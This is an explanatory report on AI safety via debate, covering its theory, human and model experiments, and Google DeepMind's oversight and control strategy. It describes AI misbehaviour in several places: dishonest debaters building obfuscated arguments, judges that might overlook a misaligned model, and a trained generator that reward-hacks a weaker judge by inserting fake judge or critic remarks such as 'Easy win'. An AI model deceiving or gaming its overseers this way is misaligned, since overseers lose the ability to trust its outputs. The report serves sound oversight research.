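# Who pursues AI safety via debate in 2024–2026, and what priority they give it

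## What AI safety via debate is and how a group's commitment to it can be measured

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge (a human or a weaker AI model) decides who argued better, and the verdict serves as the reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several universities have since worked on it. How much priority each group gives it is harder to establish and depends a good deal on what one measures.

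### The problem and the game

Developers train language models partly by rewarding good outputs, which requires a way to judge them. A program can check a sum with a known answer. For most other work, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful.

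*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes dozens of choices that could reasonably have gone another way. It may also break rules that nobody thought to write down, for instance by calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert reading the finished paper would have trouble spotting that. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight.

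One could ask a second AI system to point out flaws in the first one's work, but the criticism may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to see, and so may the criticism of that criticism. Irving and colleagues propose continuing this exchange, with the two systems attacking each other's arguments until the dispute reaches something a human can settle.

In the simplest version of the game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to maximise its chance of winning. One model can play both sides, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. After training, users can ask for an answer without running the debate.

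In the 2018 paper's example, two debaters are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who heard nothing more would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. Each debater picked the single point most damaging to the other, so the judge heard nothing about beaches or the weather in February. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one branch of it. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two Go masters, who can still count the score even though he could not have found the moves.

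Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. "AI safety via debate" presented the claim as an empirical question whose answer might differ between settings.

### What the 2018 theorem says, and the trouble with it

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources that they demand. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system may hand H a piece of evidence to check, H can also deal with NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify even where they are hard to find. Now add an opponent. Alice wins if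 she has some statement x that survives every possible reply y from Bob, which in symbols is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). More turns make the chain longer:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in this class, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally.

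Their example of counting primes shows how such a weak judge can decide a debate. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. She must also state how many are in the lower half, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, Bob picks again, and after a hundred rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and then check whether that number is prime.

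However, Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he needs the true counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect real machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem supports the narrower point that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit how strong a supervised system can be.

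OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, lists further limits. Self-play may not find optimal play, training debaters takes more computation than training a model to answer directly, and people may believe whatever they want to believe. The post also describes debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, with no guarantee that the trained system will behave robustly in unfamiliar situations.

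The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter in practice. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems, and in 2020 their *Debate update* described what they named the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many sub-claims, only a few of which are wrong, without either side knowing which. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite but whose factors nobody has published. The honest debater runs a standard test and proves that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it has none at all. One of those two statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. The honest debater can therefore say only that the argument contains a mistake somewhere,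 and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this trick would fool a careful judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The physics debates worried them more, because they found they could build such arguments for all the questions they had been studying, and the only evident way to find the flaw was to check every step. To build one, a debater chooses a sub-claim that would have about an even chance of being true even if the answer were wrong, builds on it, and repeats. Each repetition lowers the chance that any given step contains the error.

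They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own resources. In complexity terms, this shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to a much smaller class called MA, in which one party writes out a complete proof and a randomised checker goes through it. Debate might still help a judge with arguments too long for an unaided human, but it could no longer be expected to handle exponentially large ones. Later protocols, including prover-estimator debate (2025), avoid the problem for certain classes of question.

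### How researchers test it

Testing debate requires debaters who are more capable than the judge, but in 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, a set-up now called information asymmetry. In their one experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, each committed to a label, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a simple classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time with six that an honest and a lying debater chose between them. This large gain came on a toy problem where the debaters could not lie about the evidence itself.

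Michael and colleagues applied the design to text. Their debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story, and the judge had to answer a hard question about it using their arguments and a few short verified quotations. To measure what the opponent contributes, the researchers also tested "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge cannot trust the only adviser. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The researchers attributed this to GPT-4 being a weak debater or to prompts that did not bring out its full ability.

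Both parts of this design can make debate look more effective than it is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe that a consultant is an artificially poor adviser when it has to defend an answer it would not give itself, so they let theirs argue for its own answer. They also note that debate's advantage shrinks in experiments where the judge can read the passage. Some of the gain in the hidden-text studies therefore probably comes from debaters supplying evidence from the text, which is useful but different from helping a judge recognize a bad argument.

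Another check is to ask judges what they believe before the debate begins. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

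A separate line of research, multi-agent debate, is also called debate. Several copies of a model, or several different models, compare answers over a few rounds and then settle on one, usually by a vote. The aim is higher accuracy, and there is no weaker judge to convince and no test of whether honesty wins. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that most of the benefit comes from the voting. For one small model, a majority vote without discussion raised average accuracy from 72% to 77%. This is a good reason to doubt the value of the discussion, but it has little bearing on whether a judge can supervise a stronger system.

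### From OpenAI outward, 2018 to 2023

Debate grew out of Christiano's work on amplification, a scheme in which a human answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to an AI system. Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, adds DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as another inspiration. Researchers then tried the game on people, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the search for rules that would let a non-expert get correct answers out of experts. By the end of 2021, the three people who first proposed debate worked for different employers. Irving had moved to DeepMind in 2019, Amodei had left to co-found Anthropic, which started in 2021, and Christiano had founded the Alignment Research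 Center that same year. Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed her about debate. At New York University, Samuel Bowman took up the empirical side, and in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he called debate between AI systems with a human moderator the main agenda his group was pursuing in this area. Irving and two co-authors returned to the theory in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which presents a protocol that lets the honest side win with limited computing power.

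### Five measures of priority

Five kinds of evidence help show how much priority a group gives to debate: its place in strategy documents, the people assigned to it, published output, funding, and its use in training production models (the ones a company releases). These can conflict.

Strategy documents are the most direct measure, because in them a group ranks debate against the alternatives in its own words. But they take little effort to write, they go out of date, and some organisations don't publish one. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey run by Arb Research, cites a published agenda for Google DeepMind but enters "None" for OpenAI. It also lists several OpenAI safety teams with named staff, so an organisation can do safety work without publishing an agenda.

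Staffing is harder to fake. If a group's best-known debate researcher leaves and nobody takes over, that is some evidence that the group's commitment has fallen. But outsiders mostly have to infer staffing from author lists and job titles, which don't show whether someone worked on debate for a year or for two weeks. Surveys of the field help only partly. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* says that its compilers are specialists in almost none of the areas it covers and spent only about two hours on each entry.

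Paper counts can be misleading. A keyword search for "debate" returns work on both AI safety via debate and multi-agent debate, and specialists also confuse the two. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) classifies a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues as multi-agent debate, although its debaters argue before a judge. A lack of papers is even harder to interpret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it more difficult for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a need for multiple approvals. A paper proves that somebody did the work, possibly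 well before it was published. A year without papers could mean that a project has ended, that it is waiting for approval, or that the company prefers to keep it private.

Funding is a useful measure of commitment where a funder publishes its grants with amounts and dates. It is much less useful for large companies, which do not break their budgets down by research topic. The measure is also biased towards expensive work. A theorist who designs debate protocols needs little more than a salary, while experiments that train large models need a lot of computing. A small sum therefore does not necessarily mean that the funder thinks little of debate.

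Use in production training would be the strongest sign of commitment, because debate is meant to produce a training signal. It is also the hardest sign for outsiders to see, because companies disclose little about how they reward their models. Partial adoption is also hard to classify. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, and they call this "debate-like". Elasky and colleagues found that, when an answer is being judged, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate with less computation. A company might therefore sensibly keep the critic and drop the rebuttals, and whether that counts as debate is partly a matter of definition. A group that does not use debate in training today may still be developing it for future systems whose work its staff can no longer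 judge unaided.

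## Debate in Google DeepMind's safety strategy

Google DeepMind's main safety group has set out its priorities in a summary of recent work from August 2024, a long technical plan from April 2025 and a second summary from July 2026. All three discuss debate. In the plan, debate is the group's first choice for one specific problem, and in 2026 it still took up most of one sub-team's time. But the group as a whole has increasingly emphasized monitoring its models and getting safeguards into Google's products, and debate has played little visible part in that work.

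The group is called the AGI Safety and Alignment team. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as skilled people can. In 2024 the team had 30 to 50 members, depending on who is counted. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led it, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan also ran the larger safety organisation that the team belonged to, which included a separate team for the safety training of Gemini, Google's family of language models.

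### One of three bets in 2024

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan listed three "big bets" that the team had made over the previous year and a half. One was amplified oversight. The others were frontier safety, which tests whether models are capable of causing a catastrophe, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing internally.

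Amplified oversight is broader than debate, but all the work the Google DeepMind team reported under that heading concerned debate. In its theoretical work, the team wanted to improve on the doubly-efficient protocol of 2023, in which the work an honest debater must do grows with the length of an argument that a human could judge. An AI system might reach the same conclusion with a much shorter argument, and the team wanted the honest debater's work to depend on the length of the shorter argument instead. They expected such a protocol, if they found one, to influence which versions of debate they tested.

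Shah and colleagues' experiments so far had used language models that weren't trained to debate, and the results were disappointing. They suspected the judges were at fault, because the arguments seemed quite good but the models judging them were poor at deciding who had won. They planned to train language models to judge more like humans, then train the debaters through the debate game and see whether the results improved. The second step is important because experiments with debaters who were never trained to win can't show whether winning favours honesty.

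The team also warned that amplified oversight might not be enough even if it worked perfectly, because a model could still misbehave in unfamiliar situations. They wanted to add monitoring, adversarial training and better uncertainty estimates. They called the revision of their whole approach perhaps their most exciting and important project.

### Where debate stands in the 2025 plan

Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out the revised approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). The paper's thirty authors include Jonah Brown-Cohen, first author of the doubly-efficient debate paper, and Zachary Kenton, first author of the team's 2024 debate experiments. The paper concentrates on two dangers: misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with an AI system, and misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Debate is part of the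 plan for misalignment, which has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that has no harmful goals, and the second is to limit the damage if that fails.

To train such a model, developers need good oversight, a way to train on it, and a way to find the situations where the model might still go wrong. Debate is one way to get the oversight, and Shah and colleagues use it as their standard example of amplified oversight. On future research in that area, they write, "we plan to focus our work most heavily on debate." This statement ranks debate only against other ways of overseeing a model, and doesn't specify how much effort oversight should get compared with security or interpretability. They also say their plan puts significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security than an earlier plan from Anthropic.

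Google DeepMind's safety researchers give two reasons for choosing debate. Its theory lets them look for weaknesses in a protocol before superhuman AI exists, and language models are now good enough to test parts of it. The main alternative they mention is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's flawed judgements and try to get it to learn the intended behaviour despite the flaws. The researchers are more hopeful about improving the judgements through debate than about controlling what a model learns from bad ones. They say this hope currently rests on their belief about debate's theoretical properties, and the experiments they review had mixed results. Their preference could therefore change if the theorems turn out to have little bearing on real models.

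In the plan, debate is meant to produce feedback on any single output that is as good as a human would give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for that output and had unlimited time to reflect. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check whether the contract does what the client wanted. A second AI system trained to find flaws could point to a few lines, and the lawyers would only have to decide whether those lines are a problem.

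Better feedback helps with specification gaming, in which the model learns to exploit a flaw in the reward. It doesn't solve goal misgeneralisation, in which the model pursues an unwanted goal in situations unlike those in training. The plan therefore pairs debate with robust training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and also train it on them.

Even if debate works, Shah and colleagues expect this kind of oversight to take too many resources to apply to everything a powerful model does, particularly once the model is in use. They propose training AI judges that need fewer resources to handle most cases and pass the ones they are unsure about to something slower and more reliable, such as debate. However, a misaligned judge might deliberately overlook a misaligned model's bad behaviour. One proposed check is to give the judges made-up examples of bad behaviour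 and see whether they report them. Debate would directly decide only a small share of cases, which would tend to be the hard ones.

The second line of defence, which researchers call AI control, assumes that training may fail. Developers treat the model like an employee who might be working against the company, so they limit its access, keep logs and monitor what it does. Debate can serve as a last stage of monitoring, but much of AI control is ordinary computer security that would work without it.

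Shah and colleagues also propose next steps for debate research. Theorists would look for ways to deal with obfuscated arguments and with debaters who contradict themselves across branches of an argument. They would also try to replace the idealised players in the theorems with something closer to real people and models. Experimenters would look for tasks hard enough to need debate but not so hard that current models can't get started. Suggested experiments include debates about difficult coding problems or factual claims, with human experts as judges. Shah and colleagues think debate could be widely used within a few years.

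That was ambitious, given the practical obstacles described in the same chapter. Training debaters requires multi-turn reinforcement learning in a game with an extremely complex range of strategies, and the judge's task is harder than in ordinary RLHF. This is somewhat at odds with the plan's general preference for measures that are easy to add to existing training methods. Shah and colleagues adopted that preference because they thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, leaving little time to build anything elaborate.

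### What the oversight team works on

Fifteen months later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the Amplified Oversight sub-team still puts most of its effort into empirical work on various forms of debate, "especially more recently". The team had not yet published this work, but it had published theoretical work on prover-estimator debate. Shah and Farquhar still recommend the 2025 plan, which favours debate, as the best account of the group's overall vision.

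The team's papers don't show how much it works on debate. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside listing of the company's safety teams and their output, includes amplified oversight among the teams, but none of the fourteen publications it lists is mainly about debate, and even prover-estimator debate is missing. But Shah and Farquhar give no headcount for the sub-team, so "most of the team's effort" could mean three people or fifteen. Outsiders also can't assess the quality of unpublished experiments.

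The group says openly when it gives up on a line of research, which makes its continued work on debate stronger evidence that it values the approach. In the 2024 summary, it said it would stop investing in the "science of deep learning", the study of why neural networks learn as they do. By 2026, its interpretability researchers had moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into understandable parts, after mostly negative results. The oversight team kept working on debate even though its early results were also disappointing.

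The team also studies how people and AI systems can check facts together. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist on the team, described an AI assistant that researches a claim with a search tool and writes a report for a human rater. The assistant is better at checking facts than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. The researchers want to find out whether a rater and the assistant together can match the experts.

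The main difficulty is getting raters to trust the assistant the right amount. The assistant can raise their average accuracy and still make them less accurate in the cases it gets wrong, because they defer to it when they would have done better alone. They can also ignore it when it is right. Bridgers mentioned debate as one possible way to present the evidence, with reasoning for different verdicts side by side. According to the 2026 summary, the team later found that AI-generated evidence helped raters a lot, but that adding details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much and lower their overall accuracy. This is a concern for debate, because judges read a great deal of AI reasoning. However, they also read an opponent's attack on that reasoning, which these raters did not have.

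Another of the team's projects, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), is meant to prevent some kinds of cheating without anybody having to detect them. Shah explained it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, stressing that his opinions were his own and not Google's. For example, an AI system that has to write tests for a program and then the program itself could make the tests too easy and then write bad code that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier decision to make them easy, so the system learns to cheat.

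MONA removes that link by rewarding each step separately. An overseer looks at the tests and predicts how useful they will be, and the reward for that step depends only on this prediction. The system gains nothing from writing easy tests, since whether the code later succeeds doesn't affect the reward for writing them. The drawback is that the overseer will also turn down good ideas it doesn't understand. Shah agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that a Go program trained this way might never learn moves that its human overseers thought were bad.

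Debate could reduce this problem. Shah suggested using debate or other AI assistance to help the overseer predict where a plan will lead, so that it can approve more good plans. Work on MONA takes time that the team could spend on debate, but the two methods could be used together. If MONA becomes useful in training, the team would have another reason to want better-informed overseers.

### The priorities of the wider group

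Shah and Farquhar write that the group as a whole is now "fully in the midgame" and focuses more on "landing things in production". They pick out three highlights from the previous two years. The first is the group's effort to persuade the field that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is useful for monitoring and worth keeping readable. The others are the Frontier Safety Framework (Google's rules for handling severe risks from its models) and technical planning, including the 2025 plan.

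The highlights do not include debate as a research project, but this is weak evidence about effort, because such lists favour finished work. Shah and Farquhar's plans are more informative. If models' reasoning stops being readable, they expect to turn to AI control, and they have published a roadmap for it. They have also set up an area called Deep Alignment, which works with the Gemini teams on how to train current models. The group used to concentrate on ideas that might scale to superintelligence, and debate looks more like that kind of project. It avoided Gemini's immediate problems because it considered them poor analogies for future risks, but it now thinks that current models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for the lessons to carry over.

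Shah was more explicit in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in December 2025. He said that in the medium term the company will probably rely on AI control to argue that Gemini is safe, at least for misalignment and internal use. He usually plans three months to five years ahead, depending on the subject, and doesn't try to solve every problem on the way to superintelligence in advance.

He also said he first worried about misalignment partly because humans would struggle to oversee superhuman systems whose arguments they could not follow. He thinks current systems have not yet reached that point. This helps explain why debate can be the group's preferred answer to the problem without being its most urgent project.

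He wasn't surprised when AI companies began applying reinforcement learning heavily to language models. He had expected this for years, and he pointed out that earlier safety work such as debate had taken it for granted. Debate, he said, "looks pretty pointless if you're not using reinforcement learning". On this view, debate has become more relevant, because companies now train their models in the way the method assumes.

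Even a method that works would have to fit into Gemini's training. Shah estimated that a new model has to meet about a hundred requirements, such as speaking many languages and answering quickly, and a change made for safety can unexpectedly worsen its performance on any of the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. For outside researchers who want companies to use their work, he recommended measuring how much computing it needs, how long it keeps users waiting and how complicated it is to implement. The *London Alignment Workshop 2026* account by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, summarises similar advice he gave to theorists.

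Debate can be confined to training, so it would not slow responses to users. But it would complicate that training, and the team would have to show that the model had not become worse at something else. Debate has a senior supporter in Dragan, who Shah said now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage at which developers apply rewards of this kind. So far, the safeguards that Shah and Farquhar describe as in use are of other kinds, such as probes that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse, and monitors for AI agents working inside Google.

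The group's hiring has moved in the same direction. In the interview, Shah said that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This meant more software engineering and less machine learning research. According to the summary accompanying Wiblin's highlights of the interview, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time, though it had some open roles. Engineers can help with debate, since training two models against each other with a third as judge takes a lot of software. But in July 2026 the oversight team was still trying out several forms of debate, so it did not yet have an obvious version for engineers to implement.

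## Google DeepMind's debate experiments of 2024 and 2026

Google DeepMind has published two large experiments on debate. In 2024 its researchers prompted models to debate and tested whether this helped weaker judges reach better verdicts. It helped on some kinds of question but not others. In 2026 they used a judge's verdicts to train a model, which is what debate was designed for. Adding a critic to the training made the model slightly better at mathematics and, more importantly, made it much harder for the model to learn to fool its judge.

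### Prompted debates in 2024

Most earlier experiments with AI debaters used a single reading-comprehension dataset and hid the text from the judge. But a superhuman system would probably reason better than its overseers as well as know more. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore turned nine datasets into questions with two possible answers and drew 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the source text. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Five of these covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, and the sixth combined text with images.

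Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. The judge was either the same model or a weaker one: Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's small open model Gemma 7B. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and with the judge answering unaided. The study took about five million calls to the models.

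Judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, consultancy is probably a weak baseline, so comparing debate with no help is more informative. When the researchers hid the source text, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than with no help. But all the judges were most accurate when they could read the text themselves.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if debate made no difference). The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse with a debate. The researchers relied most on the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments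 and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. One small gain and one inconclusive result are weak support for a method meant to let weak judges supervise strong models.

Debate looked better when the researchers considered which mistakes a judge would reward in training. In practice, an AI system would usually argue for the answer it prefers. To approximate this, the researchers selected the existing transcripts in which the model had defended the answer it would have given anyway. The model's preferred answer was correct for 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

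In consultancy, where a model argued for its choice unopposed, judges tended to accept the choice whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued against the choice, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices but slightly more likely to reject right ones. Since the model was usually right, consultancy often matched or beat debate on overall accuracy. But the researchers cared more about how often judges caught errors, because a judge who approves a model's mistakes during training reinforces them.

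The DeepMind researchers also tested whether better debaters lead to more accurate verdicts, as they must if debate is to keep working when models improve. They ran debates between models of different strengths and rated each model's persuasiveness with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer. But more persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy only slightly, and mostly on questions about a text hidden from the judge. An earlier study by Akbir Khan and colleagues had found a stronger effect on a single reading-comprehension dataset, and DeepMind's results suggest that this effect may not carry over well to other tasks.

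### Why the researchers blamed the judges

The researchers read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong side. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of those, the judge had made a logical error, even though the honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and the causes were more varied. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer. Only three of the 24 failures came from poor arguments by the honest debater.

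The sample is small, but it supports Shah and colleagues' suspicion that the judges were at fault. In theory, a judge who reads a good debate about a hidden text should do about as well as one who reads the text, but these judges did significantly worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models are relatively unfamiliar with weighing two opposing arguments because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

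Changes to the procedure did not solve the problem. Three rounds of debate were no better than one. Letting debaters write four versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive one made the debaters more convincing but did not significantly improve the verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step made no difference or made it less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

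The debaters were not ideal either, because they had never been trained to win a debate. Their RLHF training had also encouraged honesty, which may have made the dishonest side weaker than in a real contest.

### How a model learns from debate

The group had planned to train its judges first, but in the experiment it published in August 2026 it trained only the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF.

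RLAIF is prone to reward hacking, in which the model in training gets higher scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. This case matters most for oversight, and it would arise if a company used its previous model to help train the next one.

The researchers recreated this situation with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When asked to solve the test problems itself, the judge got 66.7% right. The larger model's accuracy started slightly below that and quickly rose above it.

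The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. Each had a known final answer, which the researchers used to measure progress but did not show to the judge or use in the reward. They trained the model on half the problems and kept the other half for testing.

In the standard version of the game, one model plays both the generator and the critic, following different prompts for each role:

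1. The generator reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, also reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all the visible text and decides whether the generator's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

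If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy than a single verdict. Both players also lose points for breaking formatting rules, and the critic loses points for going over its word limit.

The reward for a whole debate doesn't show which turn deserves the credit, so the researchers train on one turn at a time. To train the critic, they have the model write one solution and several critiques of it. The judge scores each resulting debate, and training moves the model towards the critiques that scored well. To train the generator, they have the model write several solutions to one problem and a critique of each. About half of the examples train the generator and half train the critic, but all update the same model.

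The researchers compared this set-up with two others. The first was plain RLAIF, which used the same generator and judge but no critic. The second, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaced the judge with a program that checked the final answer against the known one. RLVR gives an approximate upper limit on what a model could learn from a judge.

### Two points of accuracy and a more reliable judge

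The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the true answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. A useless judge can still have high accuracy. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts almost everything will be right about 75% of the time, but its MCC will be close to 0.

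Under plain RLAIF, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. The generator had learned to write comments in its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or from the critic, Bob, which was not taking part. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

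One problem was about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The generator assumed that the last letter to arrive would be the first one typed after lunch, although the secretary might have typed it before lunch or received it later in the afternoon. It added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted the solution even though its answer, 128, was wrong.

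With a real critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.74% on the test problems, compared with 72.63% for plain RLAIF and 77.30% for RLVR. The headline result, that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, comes from these three figures:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate gained 2.11 percentage points, or 45% of the 4.67-point gap between plain RLAIF and training on the true answers (RLVR). The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than plain RLAIF's, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The 45% is quite uncertain, because they based the comparison on four debate runs with different settings, three RLAIF runs and only one RLVR run. If the true RLVR peak were one point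 higher, the share would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, 57%.

The researchers consider the judge's stability more important than the two-point gain. They had to look at the true answers to find each method's peak, but a developer training a model to summarise long documents or do open-ended research would not have those answers and would see only the reward. Under plain RLAIF the reward keeps rising after the model has started getting worse, so the developer would have no obvious reason to stop. Comparing the two peaks therefore favours plain RLAIF, because it assumes that training stopped at the right moment. With debate, stopping late would do much less damage.

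The critic helped partly by finding real mistakes. In one problem, the generator based its answer on a value that was impossible under the problem's conditions. The critic pointed this out within its 100-word limit, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the solution. But the critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems and to attack correct solutions. In another debate, it falsely claimed that a sound solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the steps and dismissed the objection.

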